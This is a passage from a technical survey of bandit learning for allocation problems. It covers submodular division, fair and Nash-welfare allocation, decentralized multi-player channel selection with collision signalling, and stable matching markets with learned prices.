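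The planner runs this algorithm on estimated values. Whenever the algorithm needs the value of a division, the planner uses that division for n rounds and supplies the average total value. When the algorithm finishes, the planner uses the division it returns for all remaining rounds. *A Framework for Adapting Offline Algorithms to Solve Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2023) had developed this kind of reduction for a single agent.

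Pokhriyal and colleagues prove that if each agent's estimated values are all within ε of the truth, the final division is worth at least

(1 − 1/e) × the optimum − (4MK + 2M)ε,

apart from a small rounding error. Their accounting allows for (MK)² steps, with (MK)⁵ random samples for each of the MK pairs in every step, so the planner may have to test (MK)⁸ divisions.

Testing adds at most (MK)⁸n to the regret. The error in an average shrinks like √(ln T/n), so the loss after committing is of order M²KT√(ln T/n). The sum is smallest when n grows like T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the regret is then of order

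M⁴K^(10/3) · T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3).

This guarantee is useful only for very long runs. With three agents and three items, the method may need 43 million tests, although there are 4³ = 64 possible divisions, including those that leave items unallocated. UCB1 could treat each division as an arm, and its regret against the true optimum would be of order √(64T), up to a logarithmic factor. With three agents, the possible divisions outnumber the tests only when there are at least 25 items, and at 25 items both numbers are about 10¹⁵.

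### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Three features could explain why this regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T: the planner sees only totals, the oracle is approximate, and all exploration happens before the planner commits.

Observing only the total reward does not by itself change the exponent of T in the regret. In the assignment problem with arbitrary rewards, it raises the minimax regret by a factor of M, but the regret still grows as √T. Using an approximate oracle does not change the exponent either, since CUCB with such an oracle has a √T regret bound, up to a logarithmic factor.

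Exploring first and committing later can lead to regret of order T^(2/3), even with two ordinary arms. If the planner tries each arm n times, the trials can add regret of order n. They also can't reliably detect a gap of order 1/√n, so the planner may commit to the worse arm and lose about T/√n. Balancing the two losses gives n = T^(2/3). UCB avoids this problem because it soon stops trying a clearly bad arm but keeps testing a close one.

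The planner can't simply switch to UCB here. Continuous greedy's approximation guarantee requires submodular values, and upper confidence bounds on the values of divisions need not be submodular, so the algorithm could do badly with them. Explore-then-commit avoids this problem because it only needs averages that are close to the true values.

For the simpler problem of choosing a set of at most m items, Nie et al. proved a regret bound of order d^(1/3)m^(4/3)T^(2/3)√(ln T) for a greedy explore-then-commit method in *An Explore-Then-Commit Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Under Full-Bandit Feedback*. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) then gave a polynomial-time algorithm, Sub-EW, whose regret grows like √T with the same feedback and benchmark. Sub-EW explores throughout by drawing choices with exponential weights.

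| Method | Feedback | Benchmark | Exploration | Growth with T, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 on whole divisions | Totals | Optimum | Throughout | √T |
| CUCB | Each base arm | αβ of the optimum | Throughout | √T |
| Nie et al., size limit | Totals | 1 − 1/e of the optimum | First | T^(2/3) |
| Pokhriyal and colleagues, division among agents | Totals | 1 − 1/e of the optimum | First | T^(2/3) |
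| Sub-EW, size limit | Totals | 1 − 1/e of the optimum | Throughout | √T |

With a size limit, then, the exponent 2/3 comes from the exploration method. The benchmark can also matter. Tajdini, Jain and Jamieson (2024) proved that T^(2/3) regret is sometimes unavoidable when the learner sees only totals, but they measured regret against the set a greedy procedure would find, which can be worth more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum.

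Sub-EW's guarantee doesn't cover dividing items among agents when each item can go to only one agent. This restriction is a matroid constraint, which *Bandit Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026) studies. Pokhriyal and colleagues prove no lower bound for their problem and leave open how regret must depend on the number of agents.

### Maximizing the product instead of the sum

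A planner who maximizes total value may leave some agents with nothing. Suppose the planner chooses one of two options for both agents in each round. Agent A gets 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, while agent B gets 0 from the first and 0.6 from the second. Always choosing the first option maximizes the total but gives B nothing.

Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of the agents' expected rewards, rules out leaving any agent with nothing, because the product would then be zero. If the planner chooses the first option with probability p, the product is p × 0.6(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A then gets 0.5 per round on average and B gets 0.3.

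Hossain, Micha and Shah (2021) studied how to learn such a distribution for M agents and K options. In each round, the planner draws one option, every agent receives its own random reward from it, and the planner sees all M rewards. Regret is the Nash welfare lost compared with the best distribution. Their best bound was of order min(MK, √M · K^(3/2))√T, up to logarithmic factors.

*An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) reduced this bound to √(MKT) + MK with a fast algorithm and √(KT) + M²K with a slow one, again up to logarithmic factors. The slow algorithm's regret bound grows at a nearly optimal rate for large T. If every agent except one always gets a reward of 1, the product equals the remaining agent's reward, so the lower bound of order √(KT) for an ordinary bandit applies.

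Economists often define Nash welfare as the geometric mean of the M agents' utilities, the M-th root of their product. Taking the root doesn't change which distribution is best, but it changes the regret. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) proves an upper bound of order K^(2/M)T^((M−1)/M), up to logarithmic factors, and shows that no algorithm can improve the exponent of T. This bound grows as T^(2/3) with three agents and T^0.9 with ten.

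The root is very steep near zero. Suppose two of three agents get 1 per round and the third gets 0.001. If the third agent instead gets nothing, the product falls by 0.001, but the geometric mean falls by 0.1, which is a hundred times as much. After t observations of an event with a probability near zero, the estimate can still be off by about 1/t. Its M-th root can then be off by about t^(−1/M), which adds up to about T^(1−1/M) over T rounds.

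If an adversary sets the rewards, no algorithm achieves sublinear regret in T under bandit feedback. When the planner sees the rewards of all options, regret of order √T is possible, and it can be logarithmic if at least one agent is indifferent between the options.

In these models, all agents share the chosen option. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the product form for a planner who assigns agents to arms, such as geographic regions, and can test some arms before each assignment. The algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T.

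### Fair shares of items that keep arriving

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024), in *Honor Among Bandits*, consider items of a few types that arrive one at a time. The planner draws the recipient at random from a distribution that depends on the item's type, then sees only that agent's value for the item. The aim is to maximize the total value subject to one of two fairness conditions:

- Envy-freeness in expectation: no agent would expect more from another agent's share than from its own.
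- Proportionality in expectation: every agent expects at least 1/M of the value it would get from all the items.

Suppose agent A values the two types of item at 0.9 and 0.1, agent B values them at 0.6 and 0.4, and both types are equally common. Giving A every item of the first type and B every item of the second is worth 1.3 per pair of items. But B values A's share at 0.6 and its own at 0.4, so B envies A. Giving B a sixth of the first type as well is just enough to remove the envy, and it reduces the total to 1.25.

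Errors in the estimates can now make the division unfair as well as inefficient. If the planner thought B's values were 0.55 and 0.45, it would give B at most a tenth of the first type, and B's expected value would be about 0.45, below the proportional share of 0.5. The conditions have to hold while the planner is still learning.

The algorithm begins by giving every agent the same chance at each item, which is always fair. It then solves a linear program to find a division that is fair for every set of values consistent with the data. In the example, giving B a fifth of the first type instead of a sixth would leave room for error and reduce total value by only 0.01 per pair. Procaccia and colleagues prove that agents with unequal values can be given this room without much loss in total value. If the first phase lasts n rounds, the required room is of order 1/√n, and the regret relative to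 the best fair division is again of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

Under proportionality, the regret exponent depends on the exploration method. *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* (2025) achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the agents' values are normalized. Its UCB algorithm solves two linear programs per round, one to keep the division fair and one to ensure enough exploration. The same paper proves that under envy-freeness, T^(2/3) is the best possible rate even with normalized values.

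Normalization helps explain the difference in rates. If each agent's values for all the types add up to a known amount, as in the example, the planner knows from the start what a proportional share is worth. Envy also depends on how much an agent values items that only others receive, and the planner can learn that only by giving the agent some of those items. With two agents, proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent if the planner gives away every item, so the rates can differ only with three or more agents.

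Yamada and others (2024) use Nash welfare to allocate items as they arrive, when the planner sees noisy values only after each allocation. Their method gives more weight to agents who have received little so far, and they bound its regret, measured in lost Nash welfare. *Keep Everyone Happy* (2024) considers many different items with only a few copies each, so the planner can't allocate each item often enough to learn its value to every agent separately. It uses contextual bandit methods, which predict values from the features of items and agents, and proves that regret under its combined measure of fairness and efficiency grows more slowly than T.

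## Users who choose channels without a coordinator

Radio devices often have to choose channels without a central controller that sees every user's results and can assign users to different channels. In the multi-player bandit problem, each of M players chooses one of K channels in every round, with M ≤ K, and sees only its own outcome. A player alone on a channel earns a random reward, whose mean may depend on both the player and the channel. If several players choose the same channel, they collide and none of them earns a reward. Regret is still the reward lost compared with always using the best matching.

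Most work uses one of two feedback models:

- Collision sensing: each player sees its reward and whether it collided.
- No sensing: each player sees only its reward, so a zero could mean a collision or a bad channel.

The two models are equivalent if a player alone on a channel never receives a reward of exactly zero. Boursier and Perchet link the second model to cheap connected sensors, which can detect a failed message from a missing acknowledgement but cannot determine why it failed.

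### The missing factor of M

Lower bounds on regret for a central controller also apply to users who choose channels without a coordinator, since a controller could imitate those users. If each channel has the same expected reward for every user, this gives the lower bound for bandits with multiple plays.

Researchers first expected the true rate to be M times higher, because users who share no information must each rule out every bad channel. For two users and channels with means 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the coefficient of ln T would be 6.52 instead of 3.26. Boursier and Perchet report that this higher rate is optimal for users who make no use of collisions.

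Players can use collisions to send messages. Suppose two players have agreed that in a certain round one of them will listen on its own channel. The other can send a 1 by joining that channel, which causes a collision, or a 0 by staying away. SIC-MMAB, an algorithm from 2019, used this method to pool the players' results and removed the extra factor of M. DPE1 (Wang and others, 2020) then matched the multiple-plays bound exactly. In DPE1, one player, the leader, does all the exploring, and the others use the channels that the leader considers best. The leader sends a message only when this set of channels changes.

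The players first need distinct ranks so that they know whose turn it is to send. To get these ranks, they can start with a procedure called Musical Chairs, in which each player tries random channels until it finds one to itself and then stays there. The players then hop through the channels in a fixed order, and each works out its rank and the number of players from the collisions.

### When players value the channels differently

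Ranks and turn-taking are not enough when each player has its own values. Some early algorithms let players propose exchanges and stopped when no exchange would benefit both sides. In the three-agent example, this process can stop at A1, B2, C3, which loses 0.3 per round, because B would like task 1 but A would lose by giving it up. In other cases, almost all of the possible value is lost. Suppose one player values channel 1 at 0.01 and channel 2 at 0, while the other values them at 1 and 0.01. If the first player holds channel 1, it will refuse to exchange, and the total will be 0.02 instead of 1.

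Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, gave the first algorithm for this problem that achieves nearly logarithmic regret without communication between players. It repeats three phases, in which the players estimate their own values, search for the best matching, and then use the matching they found for a long time.

During the search, each player is either content or discontent. A discontent player picks channels at random, while a content one almost always repeats its last choice. After trying a channel without colliding, a player becomes content with a probability that shrinks like ε^s, where ε is a small constant and s is the player's shortfall, the difference between its highest estimated value for any channel and its estimate for this one. The players' probabilities multiply, so their shortfalls add in the exponent. The players are therefore most likely to settle on the matching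 with the smallest total shortfall, which also has the highest total value.

The search works well only if ε is small enough for the gap between the shortfalls of the best and next best matchings. In the three-agent example, these total shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the factor ε^s is only about four times larger for the best matching. A smaller ε would increase this ratio but slow the search. *A Practical Algorithm for Multiplayer Bandits when Arm Means Vary Among Players* (Boursier, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that choosing a valid ε requires knowing the values the players are trying to learn.

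The METC algorithm uses collisions to send the players' estimates to a leader. The leader keeps a list of player-channel pairs that might belong to the best matching, rather than a list of channels, because a channel that is bad for one player may be good for another. For each pair, it finds the best matching that contains the pair, according to the current estimates. If that matching is clearly worse than the best one overall, the leader drops the pair. The players then try the matching found for each remaining pair, for a number of rounds that doubles with each stage.

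If the best matching is unique, the regret of METC is of order M³K ln T / Δ. The error in a matching's estimated value can be M times the error for one pair, so ruling out a matching takes about M² ln T / Δ² rounds. METC tests up to MK matchings, one per pair, and each round adds about Δ to the regret. The bound is larger than CombUCB1's by a factor of M because METC's analysis doesn't use the fact that one round provides evidence about M pairs.

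Boursier and colleagues also tested a method in which each player runs UCB1 independently and treats a collision as a low reward that occurred by chance. It was competitive with METC on one of two test problems and failed badly on the other.

### BEACON

Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the extra factor of M by having the players carry out CombUCB1 together. Their algorithm, BEACON, also has a leader, and the other players are followers. After the players have obtained their ranks and tried every channel once, BEACON works in batches:

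1. Each follower checks whether its number of observations of any channel has reached a new power of two. If so, it sends the leader the change in its average reward for that channel.
2. The leader adds a margin of √(1.5 ln t / 2^p) to each average, where 2^p is the largest power of two that does not exceed the number of observations. It then runs the Hungarian algorithm on these upper bounds.
3. The leader sends each follower its channel in the new matching, along with the leader's own channel, which the follower needs for its next report.
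4. The players use the matching for 2^p rounds, where p comes from the pair in the matching with the fewest observations. The leader ends the batch by colliding with each follower.

The margin is the same as CombUCB1's, except that it uses the number of observations rounded down to a power of two. A batch never lasts more rounds than the number of times the players have already observed its least-observed pair. A bad matching can therefore run too long by at most a constant factor.

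In each batch, the count for at least one player-channel pair reaches a new power of two. This can happen at most about log₂ T times for each of the MK pairs, so there are at most about MK log₂ T batches. With five players, five channels and a million rounds, the leader runs the Hungarian algorithm at most about 500 times, while CombUCB1 runs it a million times.

The remaining problem is that sending averages through collisions adds regret. An average of 2^p observations typically has an error of about 2^(−p/2), so digits beyond that precision are mostly noise. A follower therefore rounds its average to about 1 + p/2 bits. METC also rounds this way, but its messages get longer as p grows.

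In BEACON, a follower sends only the change in its average since its last report. Suppose the average rises from 64/128 to 67/128. The new value takes seven bits, but the change is 3/128, or 0000011 in binary, which takes only two bits without the leading zeros. Successive averages are both close to the true mean, so the expected length of a message stays bounded as p grows. The leader doesn't know the length in advance, so the follower puts a collision-free round before each bit and a collision at the end of the message. A message of L bits takes at most 2L + 2 rounds.

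Communication then adds regret of order M²K ln T, up to logarithms of K, because the leader has to contact M − 1 followers in each of about MK ln T batches. This is no larger than the regret from exploration.

| Algorithm | Gap-dependent bound | Minimax bound | Conditions for the gap-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Thrones | M(ln T)^(1+κ), for any small κ > 0 | None | Unique best matching, tuning that depends on the gap |
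| METC | M³K ln T / Δ | M^(3/2)√(KT ln T) | Unique best matching, known T |
| BEACON | M²K ln T / Δ, up to logarithms of K | M√(KT ln T) | None of these |

The BEACON bounds are the same as CombUCB1's, apart from logarithms of K, so the minimax bound is nearly optimal. Shi and colleagues call the gap-dependent bound optimal too, but they rely on the lower bound for disjoint paths, which does not apply to matchings.

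BEACON's average regret was about a sixth of METC's on 100 random problems with five players, five channels and a million rounds. The mean rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each reward was an independent success or failure. On a harder problem with several best matchings, BEACON's regret was about a seventh of METC's and close to that of a central controller running CombUCB1. The Game of Thrones algorithm had over 100 times BEACON's regret. These tests do not cover the correlated rewards that the theorem allows.

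### Fairness as the objective

BEACON also works when the goal is to maximize something other than the sum of the rewards, provided the expected reward is monotone and smooth, as CUCB requires, and the leader has an oracle for it. Shi and colleagues prove logarithmic regret in this case and test two objectives with six players and eight channels. In both tests, BEACON had slightly more regret than the centralized CUCB and much less than an adapted version of METC.

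The first objective is proportional fairness, which adds up ln(0.01 + reward) over the players. The logarithm is meant to penalize leaving any player with very little, but the test can't show this effect because every reward was 0 or 1. A player with success rate μ then contributes ln 0.01 + μ ln 101 on average. This is linear in μ, so the best matching is the one with the highest sum of success rates, just as it would be without the logarithm.

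The second objective is the smallest reward that any player gets in the round. When successes and failures are independent, its expected value is the probability that everyone succeeds, which is the product of the success rates. Maximizing this product can lead to a different matching than maximizing the worst-off player's average reward. For example, a matching with success rates 0.4 and 0.9 has a product of 0.36, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 has a product of 0.25. The first is better under this objective, even though its worst-off player has a lower average reward.

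### Objections to signalling by collision

Boursier and Perchet object that devices in real networks can exchange very little information, while these algorithms send a lot of it by deliberately making transmissions fail. They suggest that the model is too simple, since algorithms with such good guarantees do poorly in practice. They also describe a test in a real network in Rennes, where a device ran an ordinary UCB rule on three channels without signalling to other devices. After 129 transmissions, its success rate was twice that of devices choosing at random.

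One reply is that players can reduce the regret from communication. In *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the case where each channel is worth the same to every player. In their algorithm, SynCD, players send messages only when their confidence margins have shrunk by a fixed factor, and they send changes in averages, as in BEACON. They give the regret from communication as M³(K ln(1/Δ) + ln ln T), compared with K^(5/2)M³/Δ² for DPE1. Ignoring constants, ten players, twenty channels, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds give about 49,000 for SynCD and 180 million for DPE1. Even the lower figure is substantial, so the objection still applies to large networks.

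SynCD also spreads the regret from exploration more evenly among players. In DPE1, the leader incurs all of this regret, which is of order K ln T. In SynCD, all players explore and take turns on the best channels, so each player's regret bound is of order (K/M) ln T.

Collision signals are also fragile, because a single misread bit can leave the players with different plans. Boursier and colleagues suggest sending each bit several times. This works if errors are rare and random, but it makes every message longer.

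### Coordinating without collision information

In the no-sensing setting, a listener who gets a zero can't tell whether another player sent a 1 or the channel failed. If the players know that every channel's mean reward is at least μ_min, they can repeat each signal for about ln T / μ_min rounds. A player alone on the channel would almost certainly get some reward in that time, so a run of zeros indicates a collision. *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (2021) also builds a communication protocol from unusually low rewards.

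*Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) presents a strategy for players who do not signal to each other. Each channel has the same mean reward for every player. The players agree in advance on a plan that assigns each of them a channel based on their estimates of these means. Because their estimates differ slightly, the plan must avoid collisions even when two players' estimates fall on opposite sides of a boundary where the assignments change.

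Two players, Alice and Bob, choosing among three channels cannot always use the best two without risking a collision. Suppose Alice takes channel 1 and Bob takes channel 2 when those two look best. If channels 1 and 3 look best, Alice must keep channel 1, because otherwise Bob might move to it while Alice, with slightly different estimates, is still there. Bob therefore takes channel 3. By the same argument, if channels 2 and 3 look best, Bob must keep channel 2, so Alice takes channel 3. The players can then collide when channel 3 looks best and the other two look almost equal, because Bob may rank channel 1 second while Alice ranks channel 2 second, and both would take channel 3.

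Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, solved this case by placing a narrow buffer between the conflicting regions, where the players deliberately use a worse pair of channels. The later paper extends the idea to any number of players and channels. The players use a public source of randomness to choose where the buffers lie, so the true means are unlikely to fall inside one. With probability at least 1 − 1/T there are no collisions at all, and the regret is of order

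MK^(11/2)√(T ln T).

The bound grows very quickly with K. With ten channels and ignoring constants, it falls below the largest possible loss only after about three trillion rounds.

Signalling is harder still if an adversary sets the rewards, because the adversary can block any message by holding a channel's reward at zero. For M players, the best known regret bound under no sensing used to grow like T^(1−1/(2M)), which is T^0.9 for five players. Bubeck and others conjectured in 2020 that T^(2/3) was unavoidable even for two players without shared randomness. Gan (2026) disproved this in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, with an algorithm whose regret is of order M^(3/2)√(KT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound exceeds a controller's minimax rate, √(MKT), by a factor of M and logarithmic factors. The result has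 a computer-checked proof in the Lean language.

An adversary who blocks messages also reduces what the players can lose. If g channels have a positive reward in a round, the players lose at most g in that round. In Gan's protocol, the sender joins the listener's channel or stays away according to a random check on the bits of the message. A positive reward proves that the sender stayed away, which gives the listener one equation about the message, while a zero gives no information. The chance of obtaining an equation in that round is at least g/(8MK), so the players lose at most 8MK on average per equation, however long the adversary delays it.

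The players also send few messages. One player explores in every round, while the others change channels only about √(MT/K) times. The result requires a common clock, numbered players, channel values that are the same for everyone, and an adversary that fixes the rewards in advance. If the adversary can react to the players' choices, regret is linear in T for two players and three channels, even with collision sensing.

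### Players who come and go

BEACON and METC require every player to know whose turn it is to send, which is impossible if devices join and leave at unpredictable times. Ignoring the other players doesn't work either. Suppose one player occupies the better of two channels. A second player running UCB1 gets only zero rewards there, so it tries that channel less and less often. If the first player leaves after 60% of the run, the second may not notice for a number of rounds proportional to T.

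Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, propose ACE, an algorithm for players without a common clock. Each player lists the channels that seem occupied, based on how often it collides there. It explores the other channels at random and settles on one that is free and clearly the best of them. After that, it tests a listed channel with small probability ε to check whether the occupant has left.

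Testing costs about εT over the run, while a departure can go unnoticed for about ln T / ε rounds. Setting ε near √(ln T / T) balances the two, and the regret is of order

√(T ln T) + ln T / Δ²,

leaving out factors that depend on M and K. The second term has Δ² in place of Δ because a collision during exploration loses a whole reward instead of a small difference between channels.

The proof assumes that all players value the channels alike and that at most K/2 players are active at once. In simulations with ten players, several earlier algorithms had linear regret when the players on the best channels left midway, while ACE's regret levelled off. When players came and went at random, plain UCB did about as well as ACE. Zhou and colleagues obtain logarithmic regret in a more regular case, where each player is active periodically.

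### Attackers and selfish players

An attacker can imitate a collision by occupying a channel. Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks*, note that attacks in only about ln T rounds can ruin the search phase of the Game of Thrones algorithm. The players then use the wrong matching for a long time, and their regret is linear.

The version without a coordinator has regret of order (ln T)^(1+δ) + W for any δ between 0 and 1, where W is the number of rounds with an attack on at least one channel. While exploring, the players take turns in a fixed order and never collide, so they treat every zero reward as an attack and discard it. This is valid only if a channel never gives a zero reward on its own, since otherwise discarding genuine failures would make bad channels look good. During the search, the players tell each other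 whether they are content, so that an attack on a few of them can't mislead the rest.

These messages are only one bit each, but it is a strong assumption that the attacker cannot disturb them. Magesh and Veeravalli state that players exchange messages in order ln T rounds, but in their pseudocode players do so in every round of the search, which adds up to order (ln T)^(1+δ). Each player also needs a unique number from the start, and the best matching must be unique.

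A selfish player may appear to follow the protocol but report false values to get a better channel. When all players value the channels alike, the threat of punishment can prevent this. Boursier and Perchet (2020) describe a scheme in which any detected deviation triggers a punishment for everyone, so no player can gain much by cheating and the group still performs about as well as it would with a coordinator.

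For players with different values, the same work uses a weaker benchmark called random serial dictatorship, in which players choose channels one after another in random order. No player can gain by misstating its preferences, but the total can be lower than under the best matching. In the three-agent example, the average total over the six possible orders is 1.78, compared with 2.1 for the best matching.

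## Matching platforms that also set payments

In the three-agent example, the best matching requires A to give up task 1, which leaves A 0.1 worse off and B 0.4 better off. A has no reason to agree without payment, but B can compensate A and still be better off. Many online platforms match customers with providers and also set the payments, often before they know how well a given pair will suit each other.

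Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback*, study how such a platform can learn an outcome that nobody has a reason to abandon. In each round, the platform chooses a matching and sets a payment within each pair. It then receives semi-bandit feedback in the form of a noisy measure of how much each participant valued the match.

### Prices that support a matching

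The underlying model is the assignment game, which *The Assignment Game I* (Shapley and Shubik, 1971) introduced with an example about houses. One seller values a house at $18,000 and a buyer values it at $26,000, so the sale creates a joint gain of $8,000. A price of $22,000 splits the gain equally. A different price would change the split but not the joint gain.

An outcome is stable if it meets two conditions. No participant would be better off alone, and no two participants from opposite sides could both do better by pairing with each other at some price. Let uᵢ be the final gain of participant i on one side, vₖ the gain of participant k on the other, and aᵢₖ the value they could create together. The second condition is then

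uᵢ + vₖ ≥ aᵢₖ for every pair.

If the sum were smaller for some pair, those two could leave their partners and share the difference.

If each task in the three-agent example has an owner, each number in the table can be read as the value an agent and an owner create together. The price of a task is the part of that value its owner keeps. Prices of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 leave A with 0.7 from task 2, B with 0.6 from task 1 and C with 0.5 from task 3. Each cell below compares the total the agent and the owner receive at these prices with the value they could create together.

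| | Owner 1 (gets 0.2) | Owner 2 (gets 0.1) | Owner 3 (gets 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gets 0.7) | 0.9, could create 0.9 | 0.8, could create 0.8 | 0.7, could create 0.3 |
| B (gets 0.6) | 0.8, could create 0.8 | 0.7, could create 0.4 | 0.6, could create 0.2 |
| C (gets 0.5) | 0.7, could create 0.5 | 0.6, could create 0.6 | 0.5, could create 0.5 |

The outcome is stable because no pair could create more value together than its members already receive in total. A and owner 1 would only equal their current total if they matched with each other.

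Only a matching with the highest total value can be stable. In a stable outcome, the gains of any pair add up to at least that pair's joint value. Adding these inequalities over the pairs of any other matching shows that everyone's total gains are at least that matching's value. But everyone's total gains equal the value of the stable matching, so no other matching can be worth more.

Shapley and Shubik express this through two linear programs, with all variables at least zero:

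- Maximize Σ aᵢₖxᵢₖ, where the entries xᵢₖ for any participant add up to at most 1.
- Minimize Σ uᵢ + Σ vₖ, where uᵢ + vₖ ≥ aᵢₖ for every pair.

The first program has an optimal solution in which every xᵢₖ is 0 or 1, and this is the best matching. The second program is its dual and has the same optimal value. The optimal solutions of the dual are exactly the stable ways to divide the gains, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching and a stable division in one run.

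There is usually a range of stable prices. In the example, the lowest are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which give the agents 1.8 of the total 2.1. The highest are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, which leave the agents only 0.1. Shapley and Shubik prove that every such market has one stable outcome that is best for everyone on one side and another that is best for everyone on the other. A platform can therefore achieve perfect stability while giving nearly everything to either side.

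### Why lost value is the wrong measure

Regret has so far meant lost total value, which does not depend on payments. Suppose the platform chooses the best matching and sets prices of 0.8, 0 and 0. The total is still 2.1, so no value is lost. But B receives nothing for doing task 1, and owner 2 also receives nothing. Together they could create 0.4, so both have a reason to leave. A platform that tracked only lost value would not correct these prices.

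Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore measure regret by Subset Instability. For any group S of participants, compare the most it could create by pairing up among its own members with what its members receive now, including payments. Subset Instability is the largest difference over all groups:

max over S of [most S could create − what S receives].

Subset Instability is zero exactly when the outcome is stable. For prices of 0.8, 0 and 0, the largest difference comes from the group containing just B and owner 2, so Subset Instability is 0.4.

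This number is also the smallest total subsidy that would make everyone willing to stay. The platform could pay 0.3 to B and 0.1 to owner 2. They would then have 0.4 between them, and owner 2's share would also be enough to stop C from leaving to do task 2.

If S contains everyone, all payments cancel and the difference is the lost total value. Subset Instability is therefore at least as large as the ordinary regret for a round. Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and Grandi (2025), in *Stability in Online Assignment Games*, prove that well-chosen prices can make the two equal for any matching, even a poor one, so any excess over the lost value comes from the prices.

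Finding the right prices requires knowing what participants could create with other partners. A platform without this information could divide each pair's value equally. Martinez and colleagues show that Subset Instability is then at most the highest possible total minus half the matching's value. In the three-agent example, A and owner 1 each receive 0.4 when the best matching is divided equally. They could create 0.9 together, so Subset Instability is 0.1, far below the limit of 1.05.

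### MatchUCB

The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues, MatchUCB, applies optimism to both linear programs. Each round has three steps:

1. For each participant and each possible partner, compute an upper confidence bound on the participant's utility from that match.
2. Add the two bounds for each pair, treat the sums as the true joint values, and find a best matching and stable prices for them.
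3. Carry out the matches and payments, observe each participant's utility, and update the estimates for the pairs that met.

The platform has to estimate each participant's utility separately to set payments. Suppose owner 1 values B's work at 0.9 and the effort costs B 0.1. Their joint value is 0.8, and a payment of 0.7 leaves the owner 0.2 and B 0.6. If the platform overestimates the owner's utility, it will set the payment too high and the owner will receive less than planned.

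The central lemma states that if every confidence interval contains the true utility, Subset Instability is at most the sum of the interval widths for the matches the platform makes. The bound does not include the intervals for other pairs, however wide they are.

To see why, take any group S. Let V be the most it could create on its own and P what it receives now, both computed from the true utilities. Write V⁺ and P⁺ for the same quantities computed from the upper bounds. The outcome is stable under the upper bounds, so V⁺ ≤ P⁺. Raising utilities can only raise what the group could create, so V ≤ V⁺. Therefore

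V − P ≤ P⁺ − P.

P⁺ and P are based on the same outcome, so each member's payment appears in both and cancels in the difference. This holds even if the payments within S don't add up to zero, which can happen when some members have partners outside the group. After the payments cancel, the difference is the sum, over the members of S, of the upper bound minus the true utility for their current partner. Each term is between zero and the width of the interval, so no group's total can exceed the sum of the widths over everyone.

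This makes learning possible because the platform observes exactly the pairs whose uncertainty causes the regret. Plain averages would not guarantee this, because the platform could underestimate an unmatched pair and never test it.

### Regret in growing markets

Let N be the total number of participants on both sides and n the largest number present in any one round. After s observations of a pair, the interval width is of order √(ln(NT)/s). Adding these widths over all the rounds in which a pair meets gives a total of order √(s ln(NT)), where s is now its final count. There are at most N²/4 pairs, and they meet at most nT/2 times in total. The sum is largest when every pair meets equally often, which gives a regret of order

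N√(nT ln(NT)).

The platform can do better if preferences have structure. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider two kinds. In the first, every participant has one of q known types, and utility depends only on the types of the two partners. In the second, each participant has r known features, and the utility of a match is a weighted sum of the partner's features, with weights that the platform must learn for each participant. The table omits constants and logarithms, and its last column assumes that everyone is present in every round.

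| Preferences | Regret bound | Average per participant per round |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | N√(nT) | √(N/T) |
| q types | q√(nT) | q/√(NT) |
| Linear in r features | r√(NnT) | r/√T |

The bound for unstructured preferences is nearly optimal when everyone is present. Subset Instability is never less than the lost value, so a platform that keeps it low also learns the best matching. The lower bound of order N^(3/2)√T for maximum-weight matching, in which every user has to search every channel, therefore also applies here, up to logarithmic factors. MatchUCB achieves that rate, so having to find prices as well as a matching does not raise the worst-case order of regret.

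Regret of order N^(3/2) grows faster than the number of participants, so learning gets harder for each of them as the market grows. The platform needs about 100N rounds to reduce average instability to 0.1 per participant per round. In a market of 10,000 participants, that means about a million matches for each. If preferences are linear in ten features, each participant needs about 10,000 matches, regardless of market size. If participants instead fall into ten types, the formula gives a single round for the market of 10,000, because the 5,000 pairs matched in that round provide information about only 100 combinations of types. These reductions require that the platform know the features or types in advance and that they capture what participants care about.

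Jagadeesan and colleagues also connect instability to the platform's revenue. They suppose that each participant must spend ε to find a partner elsewhere, so the platform can charge fees of about that size without driving anyone away. Over T rounds, it can collect fees of order εNT and must pay subsidies of order N^(3/2)√T. The fees exceed the subsidies after about N/ε² rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

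The model assumes that the platform sees undistorted utilities, which is doubtful if they come from ratings. Suppose owner 1 rates B's work at 0.8 instead of 0.9. Prices of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 still appear stable, but the platform now sets the payment to B at 0.6 instead of 0.7, so the owner gains 0.1 by underrating the work.

### When one matching is clearly best

If everyone is present in every round and the best matching beats every other by at least Δ, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

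N⁵ ln(NT)/Δ².

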